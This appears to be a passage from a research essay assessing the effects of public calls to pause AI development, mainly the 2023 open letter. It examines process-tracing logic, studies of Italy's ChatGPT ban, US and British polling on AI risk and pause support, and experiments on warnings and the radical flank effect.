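Process tracing tests a causal claim in one case by looking for the documents and events that each explanation predicts. A hoop test looks for something that must exist if the explanation is right. Failing it rules the explanation out, or nearly so, but passing it proves little, because other explanations may pass too. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were right. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, while failing to find it weakens the explanation only modestly. BetterEvaluation, an online guide for people who evaluate programmes, also describes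 evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but warns that evaluators rarely get it.

Britain's AI policy paper came out on the day the letter made the news, so officials must have written it beforehand. It therefore fails a simple hoop test, a condition that any effect of the letter would have to meet.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a less obvious case. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, published in the newspaper Il Foglio on 1 April, Scudiero (2023) wrote that the head of the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, had in effect granted the request for a moratorium. The dates leave just enough time for the letter to have prompted the ban. The order came on 30 March, one day after most people could have heard of the letter, but the Garante's president issued it alone under an emergency procedure, so he could have reacted overnight.

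The rest of the record fits a privacy case better. The lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023) trace the order to months of media coverage of ChatGPT and to the recent data breach. Scudiero lists the Garante's complaints: OpenAI had not told users how it handled their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages properly. He also recalls that the Garante had similarly blocked TikTok in early 2021, and thought a clash between ChatGPT and European data law was inevitable. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of 12 April, set conditions for lifting the order that concerned transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training. None of these conditions would have slowed the development of a more powerful model. The letter's organisers had said that they were not asking anyone to withdraw existing products. The letter might have brought the order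 forward by a few days, but these records contain no sign of it.

The letter's organisers counted UNESCO's appeal to governments on 30 March as an early effect of the letter, and Fox News also linked the appeal to the signatories' pleas for a pause. The letter very probably explains the timing of the appeal, but not the AI ethics framework that UNESCO was promoting, which member states had endorsed in November 2021. A researcher could therefore credit the letter with the public statement but not with the policy.

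The strength of such evidence can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after somebody has seen a new piece of evidence. Suppose that a government adds an auditing rule to an AI bill, and that a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that the letter caused it. In the drafting file they find a memo recommending the rule and giving the letter as the reason. If the letter did cause the rule, they would expect to find such a memo with a probability of 0.4, since officials often leave their reasons unwritten. If it did not, the probability is 0.05, because an official may occasionally cite a famous letter in support of a decision already made. The updated probability is

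(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

The researcher moves from doubt to fair confidence after finding the memo because it is eight times as likely under one explanation as under the other. If they had searched the whole file and found no memo, the probability would have fallen only to about 0.21.

The weakest assumption is the 0.05 chance that an official would cite the letter without having been influenced by it. Politicians like to cite well-known appeals, and if that chance is 0.2, the probability that the letter had an effect drops from 0.77 to 0.46. A second memo by the same official should add very little evidence, since it probably repeats the first. Proof that GPT-4 alarmed the officials would not count against the letter, because both may have been necessary for the rule.

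Dates on documents need checking as well. A Future of Life Institute newsletter dated 31 March 2023 gives a figure of more than 30,000 signatories, but a copy of the letter that the institute saved on 5 May shows 27,565. Somebody evidently edited the newsletter weeks or months after its stated date. A researcher who treated it as a record of March would greatly overestimate how fast the campaign grew.

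### A ban that reached only one country

Unlike the letter, Italy's ban lets researchers compare people an event affected with similar people it did not. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the ban's effect on share prices in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, covering the period from 31 March, when OpenAI blocked Italian users, to 28 April, when it restored their access.

The researchers matched each of 228 companies listed in Italy with a company from elsewhere in the European Union or from the United Kingdom, in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. They divided the companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and counted information companies and professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed. They excluded banks and insurers from the main analysis, partly because European bank shares were in turmoil that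 spring.

The design, known as difference-in-differences, compares two gaps. Outside Italy, the shares of highly exposed companies did 4.7 percentage points better than those of other companies during the ban. In Italy, they did about 4 points worse. The difference of 8.7 points is the estimated effect of the ban. Anything that moved AI shares across Europe that month affects both gaps, so the subtraction removes it.

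Other ways of measuring exposure gave effects between 6.8 and 9.2 points. In a simpler calculation using only Italian shares, a portfolio of exposed companies fell behind a portfolio of the rest by 1.5% in the first three days and by 5.48% over the whole ban. Smaller and younger companies suffered more. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly, possibly because the ban protected some established companies from new competitors.

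Bertomeu and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Investors might have feared similar bans in France, Spain and Germany, where regulators were opening investigations, so the researchers repeated the comparison with British companies alone and got similar results. Exposed Italian companies might react more strongly to any bad news about Italy, but the researchers found no such pattern in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt.

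The estimate is still surprisingly large for a four-week loss of one chatbot, especially since Italians could reach it through a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. Exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The paper suggests that investors had begun to worry about longer-lasting regulation, in which case the 8.7 points reflect fear of future rules more than lost productivity. The calculation also gives large companies more weight, so unrelated bad news at one or two of them could have moved the result.

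A second, better-controlled comparison in the same paper is between financial analysts based in Italy and analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company reached both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on results of this kind, and its abstract does not mention the share-price result.

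Nobody can use the same design for the 2023 letter, because it addressed "all AI labs" and anyone with an internet connection could read it, which leaves no unexposed country or laboratory for comparison. The Italian study illustrates the difficulty. The letter made the news two days before the ban, and if it moved AI shares throughout Europe, Bertomeu and colleagues removed its effect along with everything else the two groups had in common.

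Partial substitutes exist, but each has a serious flaw. A researcher could compare countries whose newspapers covered the letter heavily with countries where they barely mentioned it, but the first group probably covered GPT-4 more heavily too. Comparing companies is no easier, because only a handful could train anything beyond GPT-4 and the signatories asked all of them to stop. The most promising comparison may be between policies. If the letter influenced lawmakers, bills on measures it called for, such as tracking large pools of computing power, should have multiplied faster than bills on AI topics it left out, such as facial recognition. But GPT-4 could have produced the same pattern, since it also drew attention to the largest models.

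### Spillovers, delays and selective reporting

A spillover happens when an event also affects the comparison group. If both groups move in the same direction, the event's effect looks smaller than it was. The letter's message spread through translations, UNESCO's call and months of news, so it probably had some influence even in countries with little direct coverage. If it raised concern about AI by 6 points in one country and by 4 in another, comparing the two would give an estimated effect of 2 points, a third of the true effect in the first country.

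The longer the delay between the letter and an outcome, the larger the error from extending the earlier trend. In the invented example above, a researcher who misjudged that trend by only 0.2 speeches a month would be wrong by 7.2 speeches after 36 months, far more than the true jump of 1. A longer delay also leaves more time for elections, new products and accidents to affect the outcome. For a law passed three years after the letter, an extended trend is close to useless, and documents are better evidence.

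Very short windows can mislead too. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries during the ChatGPT ban. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Measuring only those two days would have exaggerated the harm, though a comparison of whole months might have missed the drop altogether.

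Campaigners and their opponents choose which findings to repeat. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute cited a request to the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases as a sign of growing momentum. The Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy had made that request in the same week as the institute's letter calling for a pause. A draft of the request dated before 29 March, when the letter was published, would show that the letter did not prompt it. The institute had no reason to look for such a draft, or to list the proposals that stalled after the letter appeared.

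Critics of regulation did something similar with the Italian study. *A cautionary tale* (2023), a press release from WashU, where Bertomeu works, said in its headline that the ban had hurt the economy. Bertomeu added that the data showed "what can go wrong" when regulators act without consultation or cost-benefit analysis. But the paper reports no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, and says its results should not be treated as a measure of "actual damages suffered by the Italian economy".

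People also keep quoting early figures after the papers they came from have been replaced. The finding that Italian developers' output halved comes from an April 2023 version of a paper. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that version, and its title emphasizes that the effects differed. Anyone who quotes the older figure as the loss from a pause should at least say that it covers two days.

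## Public attention and opinion before and after the calls

A call for a pause can reach newspapers and social media within hours, so any effect it has should appear first in public attention. Changes in opinion are harder to track because pollsters have to ask the same question before and after the call, and few have done so. Almost all the data come from the United States, and most concern the 2023 letter.

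### One day on Twitter

Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, collected tweets from 15 March to 12 April 2023, about two weeks on either side of 28 March, which they took as the day the letter became public. To find people who knew the technical terms, they searched for tweets that mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT together with "generative", "LLM" or "large language models". They linked accounts that had replied to, retweeted or mentioned one another, and this produced a network of 1,323 accounts.

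To measure sentiment, Jess and Bayhan ran the tweets through VADER and TextBlob, two programs that score a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The daily average stayed slightly above zero all month, between 0.020 and 0.181 with VADER and between 0.046 and 0.154 with TextBlob. They concluded that the letter had very little influence on sentiment. They also counted tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm", which they considered the letter's most prominent words. The number of these tweets surged on 28 March and returned to its earlier level the next day. Retweets of a few influential accounts made up much of the surge.

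The steady sentiment scores are weak evidence about whether opinion changed. VADER and TextBlob score tone, so a tweet that praises the signatories and one that cheerfully mocks them can get the same score. The two programs also sometimes disagreed. One tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT scored −0.681 with VADER and 0.047 with TextBlob. The period before the letter was also unusual because it began the day after OpenAI released GPT-4.

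The surge is better evidence that the letter drew attention, but the study probably missed most of the discussion because its search terms only found tweets that named OpenAI or ChatGPT. The surge was also over by 29 March, when newspapers reported the letter, so this small group of technically minded users may have moved on before most people had heard of it.

They also found that on 19 March few accounts in the network were within Sam Altman's reach through chains of replies, retweets and mentions, but by 2 April most were. The daily data show that his reach grew between 23 and 25 March, before the letter became public, so comparing only 19 March with 2 April could wrongly credit the growth to the argument over the letter.

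### News coverage was already climbing

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles cover the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages in its text are 132 articles before the launch and 842 after it, or about 6.4 times as many. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) reports a similar rise for headlines in ten European and American newspapers, from 273 to 1,409 between the same two periods.

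The coverage also focused more on danger. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to tag language about danger, such as warnings and risky situations, and found it in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after. Two people then read 200 sentences containing such language from each period. By one reader's count, the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64%, and by the other's from 31% to 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific dangers such as fraud, though vague threats from AI also became about twice as common.

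Both studies include the letter in the period after ChatGPT's launch, so neither can separate the effects of the two. The letter could have affected only the last two of the six months from December to May. Warnings about AI tripled as a share of the language that Ryazanov and colleagues tagged. Some of those warnings must have come from the letter, but a single average for the six months can't show how many.

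The growth in media coverage of chatbots was well under way before the letter appeared. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, plotted online and television coverage for CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Online coverage of ChatGPT began to pick up in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and Google announced its own. Television stations began to run stories about chatbots nearly every day at about the same time.

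A larger collection of articles might allow a proper test. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and sorted the harms they described by type. They compared countries and political leanings, and found that in the United States right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use and left-leaning outlets most about social, economic and environmental harm. Someone could divide these articles at 29 March 2023 and count those about losing control of AI week by week. However, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of dead links. If older links fail more often, the collection would show coverage growing faster than it did.

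### How many Americans supported a pause

On 3 April 2023, five days after the letter made the news, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Support was 69% (41% strongly), 13% were opposed and 18% were not sure.

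The original question mentioned only the supporters' side, so a few days later YouGov tried other wordings on 1,000 adult citizens, randomly divided into three groups. One group got a plain question that did not mention the letter, and another got the original wording. The third got the original wording plus a statement that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Later in April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked its own version. It told people that some technology leaders had signed the letter and gave the opposing view of others.

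| Poll, April 2023 | People asked | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 | Signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About 333 | Neither side | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About 333 | Signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About 333 | Signatories and critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 or 21 April | 2,444 | Some leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% |

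In YouGov's experiment, changing the wording shifted support by at most 4 points, less than the margin of error for groups of that size. But support under the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later, a drop that is probably too large to be sampling error. Excitement around the letter may have been fading, but YouGov had also changed the poll. In the later version, it asked people about nine possible causes of human extinction before asking about the pause, and it interviewed only citizens. Because these changes coincided, the drop is not a reliable measure of how fast the letter's influence wore off.

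Rethink Priorities may have found a lower figure because its question was more balanced or because it recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match the US population, but people on Prolific seem to see less risk in AI than demographically similar Americans do.

Polls gave very different estimates of how many Americans wanted to slow AI development. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists 2023 polls in which 33%, 72% or 82% wanted slower or more cautious development. The lowest figure comes from Public First, which also offered the option of continuing at the same pace, which 39% chose. The higher figures come from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. Its polls asked people to choose between slowing down and speeding up, and one had them read short arguments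 first. A researcher who compared a Public First poll from before a call for a pause with an AI Policy Institute poll from after it could find a rise of about 40 points caused entirely by the difference in questions.

No one seems to have polled the public about a pause before the letter, so nobody can tell whether the letter persuaded people to support one or only prompted pollsters to ask about it.

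### Questions that pollsters repeated

The safest way to track opinion over time is to compare answers to the same question. The table lists the main survey series that allow this and how answers in each changed around the calls.

| Question | Results | Movement around a call |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026): more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | Up 14 points in the year of the 2023 letter; up 2 in the year of the 2025 statement |
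| YouGov (2025) and earlier polls: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | No figure from before the letter; a fall after it |
| YouGov: AI will have a negative effect on society | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) | The rise came before the 2025 statement |
| YouGov (2023), Britain: AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 5% (2016), 7% (February 2022), 17% (mid-2023) | Up 10 points, but over 15 months |
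| Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), on a Quinnipiac poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | Up 11 points over a period that includes the 2025 statement |

Pew's series shows the clearest change in trend. Concern rose by 1 point between 2021 and 2022, and at that rate it would have reached 39% in 2023. It reached 52% instead and has hardly moved since. But Pew asks the question only once a year, and the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the May statement on extinction also fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The letter may have contributed, but its share of the rise cannot be measured from this series. YouGov's British figures have the same weakness, because the last two are 15 months apart.

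Fear of extinction followed a different pattern. YouGov first asked Americans about it on 3 April 2023, days after the letter, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024, according to a survey reported by MarketingProfs. The letter and GPT-4 may have caused alarm that wore off, or concern may have been falling for some time before anybody measured it. It was back at 43% in June 2025, four months before the Statement on Superintelligence. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a rise of 6 points between two of them is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

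The national average also hides a growing gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Sanders's demand for a pause in August 2026 might have made some liberals more concerned, but so might the Hugging Face break-in in July. Figures from two dates three years apart can't separate these effects or show whether the gap opened long before either event.

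Rethink Priorities has asked Americans since April 2023 how much they worry about AI in their daily lives. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in the first survey to 56% in its Pulse survey of about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. Rethink Priorities measured the change by the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person from one survey worries more than one from another, where 0.5 means no difference. This was 0.59 for early 2025 compared with April 2023, a modest increase, but only 0.51 compared with the summer of 2024, so worry seemed to be levelling off. These results cannot show the letter's effect, because Rethink Priorities first asked the question after the letter and did not ask it between June 2023 and July 2024.

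The Sentience Institute does have figures from before ChatGPT. Its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey questioned 3,500 people in all in 2021 and 2023 (Anthis, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). According to the Sentience Institute (2023), Americans expected more harm from AI in the later survey, but support for banning the development of sentient AI rose only from 58% to 62%. In 2023, 69% supported the six-month pause, but the 2021 survey had no comparable question. As a measure of the letter's effect, AIMS has much the same problem as Pew's series, with an even longer gap between surveys.

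Our World in Data (2026) lists two YouGov surveys, each updated twice a year, among the few sources that track opinion about AI over time. One asks working Americans whether they fear automation of their jobs, and the other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The surveys run often enough to show a change in trend, but neither question is about slowing AI down or controlling it.

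These series show no change in trend that can be attributed to the October 2025 statement. Semafor reports a rise similar to Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, where the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good went from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. But YouGov's figure for AI's effect on society had already risen by 13 points in the six months before July 2025, so people were turning against AI well before the statement. Fears that had little to do with superintelligence also grew. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of employed adults concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

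### From the 2025 statement to autumn 2026

The Future of Life Institute had a good opportunity to measure the effect of its own statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and completed 17 days before the statement's launch. Asking the same people, or a similar sample, the same questions in November would have allowed a before-and-after comparison. Without that second survey, the first shows opinion at only one point in time, and it comes from an organisation with an interest in the answers.

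Several polls since then have asked whether AI is moving too fast. Fox News found that 60% of registered voters thought so in January 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% of adults for February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% from a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. These similar results do not establish that the summer's calls had no effect, because different organisations ran the polls and Fox News surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

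The polls differ too much to show whether opinion shifted by a few points between them. Fox News asked voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development in the United States. Pew recorded 16% who were not sure. Two YouGov polls show how much such details can matter. In the first, on 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, the figure was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the overall figure must have been lower. A gap of a few points between Pew in February and AP-NORC in September could therefore come from the questions, and two similar results could conceal a real change of the same size.

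The other September 2026 polls also lack an earlier version. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published four days after Amodei's essay, reports that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

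No usable data series covers the most recent calls yet. Pew asked its yearly question on 22–28 June 2026, a month before employees of the leading laboratories published their statement. If it keeps to the same schedule, its next result will come in mid-2027 and will reflect the combined effects of a year of calls, accidents and new models.

### Support without priority

High support for a pause is weak evidence of salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others. In 2023, when most polls found majority support for a pause, AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. In an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 51% supported a pause, but only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war.

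AI still ranked low among voters' priorities three years later. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding could shift the 7% by several points, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a political priority.

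One explanation is that many people had no settled view until a pollster asked. Rethink Priorities warned that its poll might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions" on a subject new to most people. YouGov found a sign of this in its April 2023 experiment, where 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general but 46% were concerned about AI causing it. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. Mentioning a cause apparently prompts people to worry about it.

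Given this combination, politicians would offend few voters either by imposing a pause or by ignoring the request for one. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so voters who do care have no obvious party to reward. The pressure on politicians can be much greater where AI affects people directly. Common Dreams (2026) reported that objections to data centres near people's homes had come to dominate the 2026 election season.

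Salience is also more useful to measure after future calls than support for a pause. A week after the 2023 letter, support was already at 69%, so a second letter would have had limited room to raise it. The share of people who put AI among their main concerns was close to zero and could have risen a great deal. A monthly poll that asked voters for their top two issues, in the same words each time, would be more likely to detect the effect of a call than another question about a pause. It would still be hard to separate that effect from the effects of other events at the same time, which researchers can do only by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group.

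## Experiments on exposure to warnings and radical demands

Several teams have shown warnings about AI to randomly chosen people and compared their answers with those of people who saw none. However, the study that asked most directly about the 2023 pause had no comparison group.

### News items about the pause

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that aims to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, recruited Americans through Prolific. It asked them the same questions before and after showing each of them one of seven news items about AI. One question was whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another was whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. About 50 people saw each item. The observatory reported 300 participants in its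 summary of these two questions but 350 in a companion summary.

On average, the share answering Yes to the laboratory pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share answering No fell from 39% to 27%. The rest chose Maybe. The share answering Yes to the government moratorium rose from 22% to 35%. Fox News was the only outlet whose coverage was followed by fewer Yes answers. The share answering Yes to the laboratory pause was highest after CNN and CNBC coverage, at 54% each. For the government moratorium, it reached 52% after CNBC coverage and 44% after CNN coverage.

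The observatory also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were about AI and how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt. The table shows the average rise for five of the items.

| News item | Rise in concern | Rise in likelihood of voting |
|---|---|---|
| CNN: Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on why AI needs a six-month pause | 1.3 | 1.2 |
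| Time: Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for shutting AI down | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Fox News article: an AI "godfather" on human extinction | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fox News video: the White House responds to concerns | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The observatory suggested that trust explained the differences. More than 80% of viewers had some trust in CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the content also differed, since the CNN, CNBC and Time items featured people arguing for a halt, while the Fox News video was about the White House. The observatory would have had to show the same text under different outlets' names to separate the effect of the outlet from that of the argument.

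With 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the ranking of outlets is unreliable. The average rise of 15 points is harder to dismiss as chance, but without a control group that watched an unrelated item, we can't tell how much of it the news items caused. People who answer a question, watch an alarming video and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers expect. Some would also have changed their answer just from thinking about it longer. When YouGov randomly varied its wording that month, mentioning the letter raised support for a pause by only 4 points, which could have been chance. A single sentence should persuade fewer people than a news item does, but the observatory's 15 points is probably still an overestimate of the items' effect.

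*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard event at which Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. This suggests that warnings mostly change newcomers' views. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already alarmed, and Soares helped to run the survey.

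### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the pause letter worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of this argument. Talk of extinction supposedly distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies keep discussion on the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems.

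In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from the immediate harms of AI. They ran three preregistered online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All were American except for 1,500 British people in the May study.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would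 be.

The table shows how far the catastrophic headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31, uncertain |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
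| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means that chance could easily explain a result once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because, with 69 registered hypotheses, they could expect three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June study. If anything, the catastrophic headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The results are good evidence that reading a few such headlines does not make people noticeably less concerned about immediate harms.

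These experiments are much weaker evidence about politics. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The steps that Swoboda and colleagues list mostly concern executives and politicians, and an average of individual ratings doesn't show how legislators or funders behave. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt some of those steps, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and that more money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the argument without relying on him.

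### From concern to signing a petition

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI lead people to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The statements concerned jobs and working conditions, not extinction.

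The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of three Change.org petitions. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points. Across all groups, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample did. This gap is a reason to distrust the observatory's voting question, which also asked about intentions.

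The effect on opinion did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. The US election and the fall of the German government happened in between and may have obscured a small effect. Still, if a warning's effect disappears within two months, the warning has to reach people repeatedly or reach someone who can act on it quickly.

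### The radical flank effect

A call can also change how people see other campaigners. The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate groups caused by a group with extreme demands or methods. It is positive if the radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame the whole movement for what the radicals do. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term and, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), found the effect in donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970.

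Historical cases cannot easily show whether radical activism changes support for moderates or results from it, because activists may turn radical when moderates are already gaining support. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, therefore ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, described identically to everyone.

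The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years (the moderate agenda) or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year (the radical agenda). It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, and from 5.01 to 5.25 on a different scale in the animal rights experiment. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support in either experiment. An open letter resembles a radical agenda pursued peacefully. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group was 70.2 when the agenda was radical and the tactics were peaceful, and 68.4 when both were moderate. With roughly 400 people in each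 condition, chance could easily produce that gap, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The radicals themselves lost support, whether their agenda or their tactics were extreme. The experiments also made a positive effect easier to find, because people read the two descriptions one after the other, which sharpens the contrast, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same.

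Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the radical flank effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds disruptive protest. The researchers linked the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But the protest made national news, so there was no unexposed group, and other climate news could have contributed to the 3.3-point rise. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, concluded that surveys around real events had supported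 the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

Larger and later studies have been less favourable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment that randomly exposed 8,001 French people to protests of varying severity and found no gain for a moderate group. The more extreme the protest, the more support fell for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found more support for moderates in a British experiment, but only a drop in support for the radicals in an American one.

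### From blocked roads to open letters

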